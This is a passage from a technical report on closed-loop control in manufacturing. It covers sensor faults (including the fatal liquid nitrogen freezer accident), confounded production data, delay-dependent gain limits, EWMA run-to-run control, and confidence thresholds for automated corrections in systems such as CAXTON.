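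The fault does leave a trace in the machine's settings, because the controller has to change them to create the offset. A chart of the settings would show a shift that no new tool or material explains. The shift doesn't prove that the sensor is at fault, since the controller would make the same change to correct real drift, but it gives engineers a reason to check.

### The freezer that read empty

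*Fatal Liquid Nitrogen Release at Foundation Food Group* (2023), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes an accident in which an automatic controller acted on a false reading. It happened at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, that froze diced chicken in a bath of liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. The controller was conventional, but one using machine learning with the same sensor would have received the same false reading.

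The freezer measured the depth of the bath with a bubbler tube, which releases a steady flow of gas beneath the surface. The deeper the liquid, the higher the gas pressure, so the pressure indicates the level. On 28 January 2021, probably while maintenance workers were looking into a freezing problem, the tube was bent so that its tip was above the level at which the freezer would overflow. The reading fell to zero, and the controller kept adding nitrogen. The liquid overflowed, vaporised and displaced the oxygen in a partly enclosed room. Six workers died, including four who had gone to investigate or to help.

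The freezer had a safety interlock, an automatic shut-off that should have stopped the flow when the level was too high. The interlock used the same tube as the controller, so the same fault disabled it. The event log for that morning contains no high-level event. To confirm the cause, CSB investigators filled the freezer with water. The water overflowed while the system showed no liquid and commanded maximum flow. With a straight tube, both the controller and the interlock worked.

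The company that designed the freezer had considered a bubbler failure in its hazard analysis, but listed the high-level alarm as a safeguard against it, even though the alarm relied on the same bubbler tube. CSB concluded that the analysis had in effect made the tube a safeguard for itself. The mistake was hard to see because the analysis grouped several causes of overflow together, and the alarm would have protected against some of them. If a valve were badly calibrated, for example, the tube would still have measured the rising liquid. An analysis of a learned controller can avoid this mistake by assuming, for each sensor in turn, that it gives a believable but wrong value, and removing from the list every safeguard that depends on that sensor.

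### Redundant sensors, plausibility checks and independent measurements

After the accident, the freezer's owner, Messer, changed the design to use two independent bubbler tubes made of stronger pipe. It also added a temperature sensor at the freezer inlet that can detect escaping liquid nitrogen and trigger the interlock, even if both tubes bend for the same reason. Messer examined other freezers of this kind and found three more with bent or damaged tubes. Two of those freezers had both of the support clamps that the design required.

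If two sensors measuring the same quantity disagree, the readings alone don't show which is right. With three sensors, the controller can use the median. If one reads 30 micrometres too high, the average is 10 too high, but the median stays within the range of the other two readings. Averaging still helps when there are only two sensors. Prinz and colleagues simulated a rolling mill with force and position sensors on each side and found that averaging the two sides halves the effect of an error on one of them. Controlling each side from its own sensors can correct real differences across the strip, but a bad reading may then make the controller tilt the rolls unnecessarily.

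Sensors based on machine learning need the same scrutiny. Two neural networks that process the same camera image do not give independent measurements, because dust on the lens affects both. If engineers trained them on the same labelled pictures, they probably also share errors.

A plausibility check can reject readings that are physically impossible, such as values outside the sensor's range or changes faster than the machine could produce. A more useful check compares the reading with the controller's own actions. A tank that has received its full volume of liquid should not still read empty, and a heater at full power should eventually raise the temperature. When a reading fails either check, the controller should stop acting on it. These checks catch gross faults, such as a bent tube, much more easily than a small, slowly growing bias.

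To find a small bias, the factory needs a measurement that the loop does not use. Suppose the bias equals one standard deviation of the scatter between parts. An engineer could measure parts on a separate reference instrument and compare their average with the target, but would need about 25 parts to be fairly sure of detecting the bias. Measuring each part on both the loop's instrument and the reference requires far fewer parts, because the scatter between parts cancels out. If the random error of each instrument is a fifth of that scatter, four parts are almost certain to be enough.

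The reference instrument needs its own calibration, and the controller must not use its readings. Using them would improve the controller but leave the factory without an independent check. The comparison also has to continue after release, since a sensor that was accurate during testing can become dirty or wear out.

### Meeting the target and damaging something else

A correction can do harm even when the diagnosis is sound and the sensor is accurate, because the sensor measures only part of what matters. This happens in metal 3D printing. In laser powder bed fusion, the printer spreads a thin layer of metal powder, and a laser melts the part's cross-section into it, forming a small puddle of liquid metal called the melt pool. Too little heat can leave powder unfused, and too much can create keyhole pores (Yeung, 2025). *Toward The Realtime Feedback Control for Powder Bed Fusion Additive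 Manufacturing* describes Yeung's controller, which measures the area of the melt pool and adjusts the laser power about 118 microseconds later. In tests on nickel-alloy plates, it made the process significantly more stable.

A steady melt pool, however, does not guarantee a dense, strong part of the right shape. In *Melt Pool Temperature Control for Laser Metal Deposition Processes-Part I*, Tang and Landers tested a temperature controller on a related process that builds up metal in tracks. The controller followed both constant and changing temperature targets well, even when other process conditions varied considerably. But when they built a part of several layers at a constant pool temperature, the tracks were not uniform in shape. They believe that pools of different shapes can have the same temperature, depending on the balance between heat entering and heat escaping.

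The controller can make the shape worse, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose that a part warms up as it grows, which at constant laser power would raise the pool temperature by 100 °C and widen the track by 20 micrometres. Suppose also that each extra watt of laser power adds 5 °C to the pool temperature and 3 micrometres to the track width. The controller cuts the power by 20 watts, which removes the temperature error but narrows the track by 60 micrometres, leaving it 40 micrometres too narrow instead of 20 too wide. The correction would fix both temperature and width only if laser power and the warmth of the part affected them in the same proportion.

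In *Melt Pool Temperature Control for Laser Metal Deposition Processes-Part II*, Tang and Landers tested the remedy of measuring the part's height between layers as well as the temperature during printing. They used both measurements to update a model of the process, then used the model to plan the laser power for the next layer. With this method, the controller kept to the target temperature and also produced tracks of a consistent shape.

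Which setting the controller changes also matters. *Melt pool size control through multiple closed-loop modalities* (2020) describes titanium printing from wire in which the controller could regulate the melt pool by changing laser power, or by changing print speed and the rate of adding metal. The researchers compared how the control modes affected the shape of each bead, the shape of the whole part, and the energy going into later layers, all of which can differ between controllers that keep the melt pool equally steady.

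### An experiment on 150-layer steel parts

Lin, Zuliani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-scale closed-loop melt pool control for LPBF via policy optimization*, ran a larger comparison on a commercial powder-bed machine. They printed stainless-steel wedges, which tend to overheat because the laser returns sooner to the same area as the wedge narrows. Each part had 150 layers, 30 micrometres thick. Some parts were printed at a constant laser power of 150 watts, and others with controllers that adjusted the power using a heat sensor sampled 100,000 times a second. The team compared its controller with one that earlier researchers had tuned by an automated search on the machine. They then scanned the parts in 3D and examined polished sections under a microscope.

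The new controller's average temperature error was only 3.4% lower than the older one's, but it violated the limits on laser power 47.5% less. Those limits exist because too little power can leave metal unfused and too much can cause keyhole pores. An engineer who compared the controllers on temperature alone would have missed the large difference in violations, which bears directly on defects.

When Lin and colleagues cut off all power commands outside the limits on the machine with a narrow range, this caused excessive lack of fusion, one of the defects the limits were meant to prevent. They therefore allowed brief violations, mostly at the start and end of each scan line, and penalised them while tuning the controller in simulation. The outcome suggests that engineers should test a safety limit together with the controller it constrains, and inspect the metal as well as the log.

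Unmeasured effects can also be good. The team had added a second penalty to discourage rapid changes in laser power. Some controllers tuned without this penalty made the power oscillate. The oscillation reduced the swelling of metal at the ends of scan lines, a benefit there was no reason to expect from the temperature target.

The general method for a factory is to list every property that the customer or the next process step relies on, and to find out how each responds to the setting that the controller will change. Measuring some of these properties, such as strength or internal porosity, may require destroying the part. The controller cannot use those measurements for each correction, but engineers can take them on sample parts made across the whole range of settings the controller may choose.

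### Why factory records can teach the wrong correction

Even years of production data may not be enough for a model to identify the causes of defects, because people or controllers chose the recorded settings in response to the state of the process. A model trained on these records learns which settings tend to occur with which results. To make a correction, it needs to predict what the result would be if it changed the setting.

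In a hypothetical moulding process, one extra bar of pressure makes each part 5 micrometres larger. On some days stiff material makes the parts 10 micrometres too small. The operators notice the stiffness and add one bar, which leaves the parts 5 micrometres too small. On other days soft material makes the parts 10 micrometres too large, and the operators remove one bar, which leaves them 5 micrometres too large. The records therefore show high pressure with small parts and low pressure with large parts. A model trained on these records without a measurement of the material will estimate that an extra bar makes parts 5 micrometres smaller, when it actually makes them 5 micrometres larger.

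More skilful operators would add or remove two bars and keep every part on target, so the records would show no relationship between pressure and size. The better a factory has controlled its process, the less its ordinary records may show about what the settings do.

A controller that uses the wrong sign increases the error it is meant to correct. At a gain of 0.2, the error grows by 20% with each part and is about six times as large after ten parts. A policy trained inside a learned process model, as in the Liveline system, can learn this kind of mistake from the model. The policy may still perform perfectly in that model, because the model contains the same false relationship.

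Adding the hidden cause to the data helps if the factory can measure it. In the moulding example, a sensor for material stiffness would let a model compare parts made from similar material at different pressures. But if the operators always set the same pressure for a given stiffness, there are no such parts. A model then cannot separate the effect of the pressure from that of the material, no matter how many records the factory has.

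### What deliberate experiments add

Engineers can break the link by changing the setting for reasons that have nothing to do with the state of the process. Suppose that in the moulding example they add random pressure changes to those the operators make. The effect that a model would learn from total pressure is then

$$5 - \frac{10}{1 + v^2}$$

micrometres per bar, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the random changes in bar. (The formula takes the effect of the material to have a standard deviation of 10 micrometres.) With no random changes the answer is −5, with $v = 1$ it is 0, and with $v = 3$ it is 4, close to the true value of 5. If the engineers record the random changes separately and compare part size with those alone, they get 5 on average even when the changes are small.

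Such an experiment need not spoil many parts. Suppose engineers randomly move the setting up or down for each of 100 parts, by enough to shift the product 0.3 standard deviations. The true effect is then three times the standard error of the estimate, which is usually enough to establish its direction. If the specification allows three standard deviations on either side, the shifts add about 13 defects per 10,000 parts, or an average of roughly 0.1 defects over the whole experiment. Engineers can also vary several settings at once in planned combinations to find out whether the effect of one depends on another. The correction loop will start to undo these deliberate changes unless engineers turn it off. If it stays on, they have to log its changes separately.

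A physical model can replace part of the experiment. Lin and colleagues calibrated their simulation with a single layer printed at constant power, so the data alone could not show what a change in power would do. They used the equations for heat flow to predict that effect, and the data to adjust quantities such as the fraction of laser light that the metal absorbs. During tuning, they varied those quantities by up to 5% so that the controller would not depend on exact values, then tested the result on the real machine. This works for heat, where the physics is well understood, but predicting pores or strength is harder.

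Experiments also help when data on defects are scarce. In a review of monitoring and machine learning for metal printing with an electric arc and wire, Gourakani and colleagues (2026) list data scarcity among the open challenges. A good process produces few defects, and each cause accounts for only some of them. If 1% of parts are defective and a particular cause is behind one defect in fifty, 10,000 parts will contain about two examples of it. Inspectors also usually record what was wrong with a part, not why. When engineers create a fault on purpose, they know the cause and can make as many examples as their budget allows.

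Simulated faults are even cheaper, but a simulator can only produce the causes its designers built into it, so it is a poor way to discover that a symptom has a cause they left out.

Deliberate faults have a similar weakness, since a heater that an engineer turns down may behave differently from one that is failing. The results also apply only to the materials and range of settings in the experiment. Some faults are too dangerous to create with the real process running, although a harmless substitute may be available. In its tests of the freezer, for example, CSB used water instead of liquid nitrogen.

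## Choosing the size and timing of a correction

A controller that has found the right cause and changes the right setting in the right direction can still turn one small error into a series of larger ones. This happens when its corrections are too large given the delay in its measurements.

Suppose that a process has no random variation and a sudden shift puts it off target. Each measurement reaches the controller only after the machine has made $d$ more parts. With $d = 0$, the controller knows the error of the latest part before it sets the machine for the next. If $y_t$ is the error of part $t$ and $g$ is the gain, then

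$$y_{t+1} = y_t - g\,y_{t-d}$$

The next error is the present error minus a fraction of an old one.

With a gain of 0.8 and no delay, an error of 10 micrometres falls to 2, then 0.4, and soon disappears. With a delay of $d = 2$, the first three parts are all 10 micrometres too thick, because no measurement of the shift has arrived yet. The controller then receives three readings of 10 and takes off 8 micrometres for each. It has removed 24 micrometres to correct an error of 10, so the sixth part is 14 too thin. The seventh is 15.6 too thin, the eleventh 21.5 too thick and the sixteenth 32 too thin. On a real machine, the swings grow until a setting reaches the end of its range.

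The loop is stable, meaning that errors die out, only if

$$0 < g < 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right)$$

Su, Yu and Ogunnaike (2008), in *On the interaction between measurement strategy and control performance in semiconductor manufacturing*, derive this limit for chip production. A gain just below the limit is still a poor choice. At $d = 2$ and a gain of 0.6, the swings take about 80 parts to halve. To bring the error back to target without any swings, the gain can be at most $d^d/(d+1)^{d+1}$, which is much lower:

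| Delay $d$ (parts) | Stability limit | Largest gain without swings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.035 |

A gain chosen without considering delay can therefore be too high. In the earlier example of a drifting process, the best gain was 0.26 when the controller could measure every part immediately. With a delay of six parts, the stability limit is 0.24, so a gain of 0.26 would make the loop unstable.

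### Remembering corrections that have not shown up yet

The controller in the example went wrong because it treated three readings of one shift as three separate errors. It can avoid this by keeping a list of the corrections it has made since the measured part, and subtracting them from the measured error. If $c_k$ is the correction made after part $k$, the best estimate of the present error is

$$\hat y_t = y_{t-d} - (c_{t-d} + \dots + c_{t-1})$$

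and the next correction is $g\,\hat y_t$. In the example, the first reading of 10 leads to a correction of 8, as before. When the second reading of 10 arrives, the controller subtracts the 8 already on its way and corrects only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The parts come out at 10, 10, 10, 2, 0.4 and 0.08.

Control engineers call the general form of this method the Smith predictor, after O. J. M. Smith, who published it in 1957. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) shows that with an exact model, the delay disappears from the equation that determines stability. The product still responds late, so the first three parts in the example are off target whatever the controller does.

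Waiting is simpler. The controller makes one correction, ignores every part made before it took effect, and corrects again only when it has measured a part made with the new setting. At $d = 2$ and a gain of 0.8, the machine makes three parts at each error level: 10, then 2, then 0.4. This is slower but needs no prediction. (The CAXTON printer also waits for an acknowledgement before it corrects again.)

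### Run-to-run control with a moving average

Chip plants commonly use a form of run-to-run control based on an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), the same kind of running average as the forecast in the dead-band policy. The controller assumes that the product measurement $Y$ equals an offset plus a sensitivity times the setting $u$. Sensitivity here means how much the product changes when the setting changes by one unit. Engineers estimate it beforehand as $b$, and the controller keeps it fixed. After each run it updates its estimate $a$ of the offset and calculates the setting that should put the next run on the target $T$:

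$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \lambda\,(Y_t - b\,u_t - a_t), \qquad u_{t+1} = \frac{T - a_{t+1}}{b}$$

For example, a film might have a target thickness of 100 nanometres and a model in which each second of deposition adds 2 nanometres. The estimated offset starts at zero, so the controller sets the deposition time to 50 seconds. If the film measures 104 nanometres and the weight $\lambda$ is 0.3, the estimated offset becomes 1.2 nanometres and the next setting is 49.4 seconds. This removes 1.2 nanometres, or 30% of the error, so the weight equals the gain if the model is right.

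If each second really adds 3 nanometres, the same change removes 1.8 nanometres, and the true gain is 0.45. Writing $\beta$ for the true sensitivity, the true gain is $\lambda\beta/b$. Ingolfsson and Sachs (1993), in *Stability and Sensitivity of an EWMA Controller*, established the condition for stability without delay, which Wang and He, in *EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating*, give as

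$$0 < \lambda\,\frac{\beta}{b} < 2$$

The lower limit rules out a model with the wrong sign. The upper limit means that a controller with a weight of 1 becomes unstable if the machine responds at least twice as strongly as the model predicts. Underestimating the sensitivity is therefore more dangerous than overestimating it, because overestimating only makes the corrections too small.

Wang and He also examine a sensitivity that changes over time, as it can when the wafer polishing rate changes. If the sensitivity keeps growing, the true gain eventually passes 2 at any weight, and the standard controller fails. A version that updates the sensitivity instead of the offset stays on target, but it fails if the offset drifts instead. Engineers need to know whether the sensitivity or the offset is changing before they choose a version.

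For steady drift, such as tool wear, plants can add a second moving average that estimates the drift per run. Good and Qin (2002), in *Stability Analysis of Double Ewma Run-To-Run Control with Metrology Delay*, calculated stability limits for this double EWMA controller. Deliberately overestimating the sensitivity is cautious when there is no measurement delay, but with a delay it can make the controller unstable.

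### How a wrong model brings the instability back

Production schedules rarely leave time to measure one batch of wafers before the next begins. When a measurement arrives $d$ runs late, the EWMA controller has to compare it with the setting that produced that wafer:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \lambda\,(Y_{t-d} - b\,u_{t-d} - a_t)$$

The old setting $u_{t-d}$ accounts for pending corrections, so the formula produces exactly the same corrections as the list described above. If the data system mistakenly pairs the old measurement with the current setting $u_t$, the controller goes back to the rule that swung to −15.6 and +21.5. Every measurement therefore needs a record of which part it belongs to and which setting made that part.

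Ai, Wong and Jang (2015), in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, show what happens when the model is wrong. Let $r = \beta/b$ be the true sensitivity divided by the modelled one. With the target and the true offset set to zero, the estimate follows

$$a_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,a_t + \lambda\,(1-r)\,a_{t-d}$$

If the model is exact, $r = 1$ and the delayed term vanishes, so no delay can destabilise the loop. If the model is wrong, the controller subtracts the wrong amount for its pending corrections, and the error feeds back after the delay.

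The estimate still settles at any delay when the model error is moderate, because the absolute values of the two coefficients add up to less than 1 when $r$ is between 0 and 2. In *On the stability of MIMO EWMA run-to-run controllers with metrology delay*, Good and Qin (2006) prove a more general condition for processes with several settings, where changing one setting can affect more than one measured property of the product. With only one setting, their condition reduces to $0 < r < 2$.

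The delay matters again when the ratio is above 2. With a weight of 0.8, the loop tolerates a ratio of up to 2.5 without delay, but only about 2.1 at $d = 2$. The table shows how three controllers, all with a gain of 0.8 and a delay of two parts, respond to the same 10-micrometre shift. In the last column, the machine is 2.4 times as sensitive as the model assumes.

| Part | No memory of corrections | Memory, exact model | Memory, wrong model |
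|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −9.2 |
| 5 | −6.0 | 0.4 | −13.0 |
| 6 | −14.0 | 0.1 | −13.8 |
| 7 | −15.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 18.7 |
| 11 | 21.5 | 0.0 | −19.0 |
| 12 | 21.2 | 0.0 | −24.7 |

The controller's estimate of the delay can also be wrong. Wafi derives a sufficient condition for such an error to be safe when a linear controller acts on a stable process. If the loop is designed to approach its target exponentially, the condition is met when the error in the assumed delay is smaller than the loop's time constant, which is the time the loop would take to remove 63% of a deviation from the target if there were no delay. A loop with a time constant of 30 seconds can tolerate any delay error below 30 seconds, and a faster loop needs a more accurate delay estimate.

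### Variable delay and missed measurements

Measurement delay in a factory is rarely constant. Wafer measuring tools cost millions of dollars, so several machines share one and wafers wait in a queue, as Su, Yu and Ogunnaike note in *Effects of Sampling Rate, Metrology Delay and Process Hold*. Some wafers are never measured. Results can also arrive out of order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) handles this by using an observation only after all earlier ones have arrived.

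When no new measurement has arrived, a controller can either update its estimate again from old data or leave it unchanged. Ai and colleagues found that both methods were stable whenever the true sensitivity was less than twice the modelled one. Above that, the controller that updated only from new data was stable over a wider range of weights. In one simulation, the plant skipped 90% of the measurements and the true sensitivity was 2.6 times the modelled one. The controller that reused old data diverged at a weight of 0.34 but settled at 0.14. Without delay, any weight below 0.77 would have been stable.

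Measuring fewer parts can make a loop easier to stabilise if the controller acts only on new measurements. Stability then depends on the delay counted in measured parts, which Su and colleagues calculate by dividing the delay in parts by the sampling interval and rounding up. (They count a result available for the next part as a delay of one, which corresponds to $d = 0$ here.) In their example, a polishing machine has a delay of three wafers, and there is time to measure only six wafers in a lot of 25. An engineer who expects trouble early in the lot might choose wafers 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 25. The early samples are so close together that a second wafer is sometimes measured before the first result comes back, so the engineer must tune the controller for a delay of two. Measuring every fourth wafer instead reduces the delay to one and doubles the stability limit.

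When measurements are sparse, the process can drift unobserved between samples. Su and colleagues calculate that, for one typical disturbance, measuring every second wafer instead of every fourth would reduce the variance by 26%.

Virtual metrology uses machine learning to fill the gaps between measurements. A model predicts the thickness or etch depth of each wafer from the machine's sensors, and the run-to-run controller uses the prediction until a real measurement arrives. Su and colleagues warn that a noisy prediction can cancel the benefit of a shorter delay. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists process drift and the small number of measured wafers available for training among the remaining difficulties. Drift is what the controller is meant to correct, so if drift also makes the predictions inaccurate, the controller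 can make wrong corrections when it is most needed. The plant therefore still has to compare predictions with real measurements.

### Two stations correcting the same error

Sometimes two machines on a line respond to one gauge. Suppose a press and a grinder both affect the final thickness, and each has its own controller with a gain of 0.6 and a delay of one part. Either controller alone is stable because its gain is below the limit of 1, but together they have a gain of 1.2, which exceeds it. After a shift of 10 micrometres, the errors in successive parts are 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1 micrometres, and they keep growing. An engineer who tests the stations one at a time will not find the fault.

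Giving each station a memory of its own corrections only partly solves this. When both stations make the same change, the product moves twice as far as each station's model predicts. This is equivalent to a sensitivity ratio of 2, the edge of the range that is safe at any delay. A third station would raise the ratio to 3. An operator who adjusts one of the machines by hand in response to the same gauge has the same effect as another station.

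The simplest remedy is to let only one station correct each kind of error. If two stations must correct the same error, they can share one list of pending corrections and split a total gain between them, for example 0.2 for the press and 0.1 for the grinder.

A slow loop can also set the target for a fast one, so that the two never adjust the same setting. In the chip plant that Su and colleagues describe, electrical tests that take days or weeks determine the target thickness, and a faster loop adjusts the machine to reach it. In a similar design by Lin and colleagues for a metal printer, one loop adjusts laser power within a layer, and another uses measurements from the finished layer to choose the temperature targets for the next. In their simulations, the loop within the layer could not reach the desired temperature by itself when the model was wrong and the sensor noisy, but the two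 loops together could. They tested only a simplified version on the real printer, so the evidence for combining the loops comes from simulation.

### Corrections that cannot be undone

The rule at the start of this section assumes that the next correction can reverse the previous one. This is usually true between parts but often not within a part, because a grinder cannot put metal back and a printer cannot remove a bead it has already covered.

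When an error in one direction is repairable and an error in the other is not, the controller should aim slightly to the repairable side. Suppose that grinding has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the specification allows $L$ on either side of the target. A part that is too thick costs $C_1$ to regrind, and one that is too thin costs $C_2$ to scrap. The cheapest aim is above the target by

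$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2L}\,\ln\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

With $\sigma$ = 10 micrometres, $L$ = 30 micrometres, €2 to regrind and €50 to scrap, the controller should aim 5.4 micrometres thick. More parts will need regrinding, but the expected cost of defects falls by about two-thirds. (The formula ignores the small chance that a reground part fails again.)

Delay also limits how many corrections a part can receive. If the effect of a change shows up three layers later and only two layers remain, the controller cannot measure whether the change helped. A fast sensor does not remove this limit. The wire-and-arc metal printer in *Learning and Adaptation in Wire Arc Additive Manufacturing Bead Geometry Control* (2026) scans the bead 250 times a second but can change the wire feed only ten times a second. A controller that added up a correction for each scan would count the same error 25 times before it could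 act.

### Learned controllers under delay

A neural network can learn to allow for delay only if its inputs contain the necessary information. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, explains that when commands take effect late, the next state of the process depends on past commands as well as the present measurement. Like the controller without a memory, a network that receives only the latest measurement cannot account for commands that have not yet taken effect. Designers can add recent commands to its inputs or pair it with a predictor.

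Wafi's simulations compare a learned controller with and without a predictor. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated process without delay, and its weights were then fixed. The process had a time constant of 156 seconds and a valve that tended to stick. Without a predictor, the controller worked for delays below about 20 seconds and performed worse at longer ones. With a Smith predictor, it followed its target similarly well across the delays shown, even on an unstable version of the process that it had not trained on. The predictor used a fixed model of the process and its delay, so these results do not show how well the combination would work if the delay varied.

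Fewer experiments use physical equipment. In *RT-HCP*, El Asri, Laiche and colleagues (2025) trained controllers directly on a laboratory pendulum, which a motor must swing upright and balance. The motor needed a new command every 20 milliseconds. One method, PETS, took 156 milliseconds to compute its decisions, so it had to send eight commands at a time without feedback between them. It never got the pendulum upright, even though it predicted the motion more accurately than a faster method that succeeded.

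El Asri and colleagues' own method needed 36 milliseconds of computing time. It combined the equations of motion with a small neural network, planned a few commands ahead, and accounted for commands still waiting to run when estimating the pendulum's state. It brought the pendulum upright in 1.67 seconds on average, compared with 2.28 and 2.45 seconds for the other two methods that succeeded. The experiment supports keeping a record of pending commands, but the slow method also planned differently, so computing time may not be the only reason it failed. Each result comes from a single trained policy, and the experiment used a pendulum rather than a production machine.

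Real delays also vary, and a controller often cannot observe them. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) describes a common workaround, holding every command until a fixed delay has passed, and proposes an algorithm that adapts to the changing delay instead. If the process is slow enough, a factory may prefer the fixed delay because engineers can then test the loop at only that delay.

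A more conservative design keeps the learned model out of the fast control loop. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) used reinforcement learning to find good operating settings for a simulated industrial process with delayed effects, then passed them to a simple, tuned controller. The combination performed as well as the best learned controller and kept the simple controller's reliability. Engineers can check the simple controller against the stability limits above, which they cannot do directly for a neural network.

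### What to measure before setting a gain

An engineer can get most of the information needed from a step test. With the correction loop off, the engineer changes the setting once by a known amount and measures parts until the product settles at its new level. The number of parts made before the product starts to change gives the delay. The total change in the product divided by the change in the setting gives the sensitivity. If the product approaches its new level gradually, as when a heater warms a mould, the formulas above allow too high a gain, and the engineer needs a lower one or a model that includes the gradual response.

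Random variation makes the sensitivity uncertain. Suppose the step moves the product by 1.5 standard deviations. Averaging 80 parts before the step and 80 after gives the sensitivity with a standard error of about 10%. If the specification allows three standard deviations on either side of the target, about five of the 80 parts made after the step will be defective. Returning to the old setting and measuring again helps separate the effect of the step from drift during the test.

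The longest delay matters more than the average. The engineer should add up the time for sensing, computing, sending the command, the machine's response and the part's journey to the gauge. Some delay is easy to miss because, as Su and colleagues point out, a machine may hold several wafers at once, and a new setting reaches only those that have yet to enter. If the delay is usually one part but sometimes three, the loop has to be stable at three, which lowers the limit from 1 to 0.445. If the queue for measurement has no natural maximum, the factory can set one. Su and colleagues propose giving measurement priority to the machine closest to its maximum delay, and stopping any machine that reaches it.

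The sensitivity should also be given as a range, because it can change with material, speed and tool wear. Measuring that range can take a lot of testing. *Learning and Adaptation in Wire Arc Additive Manufacturing Bead Geometry Control* used data collected from a printer at 21 wire feed rates and 2,765 torch speed settings. A factory with a narrower operating range needs far fewer settings, but should include the conditions in which the machine responds most strongly.

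Suppose the longest delay is three parts and the sensitivity can reach 1.5 times its modelled value. A controller with no memory must keep its gain below 0.445/1.5, or about 0.30. Engineers commonly leave a safety factor of two, which gives 0.15. A controller that stores its corrections is stable at this sensitivity for any delay, but can still overshoot. At a gain of 0.8 and a delay of two parts, for example, it would turn the 10-micrometre error into −4.9 micrometres before settling.

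The product specification may tolerate less error in the modelled sensitivity than stability does. In a calculation for wafer polishing, Su and colleagues found that measuring every fifth wafer would keep the thickness variation within its limit only if the true sensitivity was between 0.61 and 1.42 times the modelled value. If only every sixth wafer was measured, no gain would keep the variation within the limit, so the plant would have to measure more often.

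## Setting the confidence at which the model may act

A correction of the right size, made at the right time, still does harm if nothing was wrong. A model's classification of an image or sensor reading is rarely certain, so the system's designers must choose a confidence threshold below which it does not act by itself. They can calculate this threshold from the costs of correcting when nothing is wrong and of failing to correct a real defect.

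Let $p$ be the probability that a correction is needed, $U$ the loss from a needless correction and $M$ the loss from a missed one. If the controller acts, the expected loss is $(1-p)\,U$. If it does nothing, the expected loss is $p\,M$. Acting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{U}{U+M}$$

Suppose a needless temperature change spoils €20 worth of parts, and failing to make a necessary one spoils €80 worth. The controller should then act whenever $p$ is above 20%, even though most of the corrections it makes near that level will be needless. If the costs were reversed, the threshold would be 80%. A factory that requires 95% confidence for every correction is implicitly treating a needless correction as 19 times as costly as a missed one.

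The formula assumes that the correction always works when it is needed. If it works with probability $q$ and otherwise changes nothing, the threshold rises to $U/(U+qM)$. In the first example, a correction that works half the time is justified only if the probability that it is needed is above 33%.

Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* that a false reject wastes a good product, while a false accept can let a defect continue down the line. A needless correction can cost more than a false reject because it also affects the parts that follow until the controller reverses it.

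### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of parts are defective, and a detector catches 95% of the defective parts but raises an alarm on 2% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 parts, 100 are defective and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 198 false alarms among the 9,900 good parts. Of the 293 alarms, 95 are real, or about 32%. A 32% chance that a part is defective is enough to act on if the threshold for acting is 20%, but not if it is 50%.

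As the defect rate falls, the same detector produces a larger share of false alarms. If only 0.1% of parts are defective, fewer than 5% of its alarms are real.

An independent second check can separate most real defects from false alarms. If a second, equally accurate detector examines the 293 parts, it confirms about 90 of the real defects and only about 4 of the false alarms, so about 96% of the parts flagged by both detectors are defective. However, requiring both alarms means catching about 90 defects instead of 95.

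Taking a second picture with the same camera is not an independent check, because a reflection on the metal that caused the first false alarm will probably still be there. If 80% of the false alarms repeat, about 158 pass the second check along with the 90 real ones, and the share of alarms that are real rises only from 32% to 36%. Even a hundred pictures would add little more if they all showed the same reflection.

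Base rates also distort a model's confidence. Engineers often train and test a classifier on equal numbers of good and defective parts, because a representative sample would contain few defects. On such a balanced set, 98% of this detector's alarms would be real. Suppose a model trained this way gives a part a 90% probability of being defective, which is odds of 9 to 1. On a line where 1% of parts are defective, the odds of a defect are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

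### How CAXTON turns images into corrections

*Generalisable 3D printing error detection and correction via multi-head neural networks* (Brion and Pattinson, 2022) describes CAXTON, a network of eight low-cost plastic printers at the University of Cambridge, each with a webcam pointed at its nozzle. Later systems have improved on CAXTON, but the paper covers every step from image to correction and several ways the corrections went wrong.

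The training images were labelled automatically. The printers took a picture every 0.4 seconds and stored it with the current flow rate, print speed, nozzle height and nozzle temperature. After every 150 pictures, about a minute of printing, the software chose a new random combination of the four settings. Because the choice didn't depend on how the print was going, the data avoid a problem with ordinary factory records, where operators change settings in response to defects. The team discarded images from the first six seconds after each change, since the plastic takes time to respond, and removed other unusable images, leaving 946,283 of about 1.27 million.

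A neural network learned to classify each of the four settings as low, good or high from a single image. Its overall accuracy on test images was 84.3%, ranging from 78.3% for nozzle temperature to 87.1% for flow rate. In the last stage of training, all 81 combinations of the three levels were equally common, so all four settings were good in only one image in 81. On a well-adjusted printer, all four are good most of the time, so the network's predictions may lead to unnecessary corrections.

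CAXTON keeps a list of recent image classifications for each setting and changes that setting only if one classification makes up a required share of the list. The larger the share, the larger the change. Suppose, for illustration, that the list holds ten classifications, the required share is 60%, and the flow can change by 5 to 20 percentage points. Six classifications of "low" would raise the flow by 5 points, eight by 12.5 and ten by 20.

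Voting removes scattered errors much better than persistent ones. If the network misclassified 21.7% of images independently, as its temperature accuracy would suggest, at least six images in a set of ten would be misclassified about 1% of the time. Ten images take four seconds, so this would allow up to nine wrong votes an hour. The real risk is probably higher, because images taken less than half a second apart share the same lighting, plastic and camera angle.

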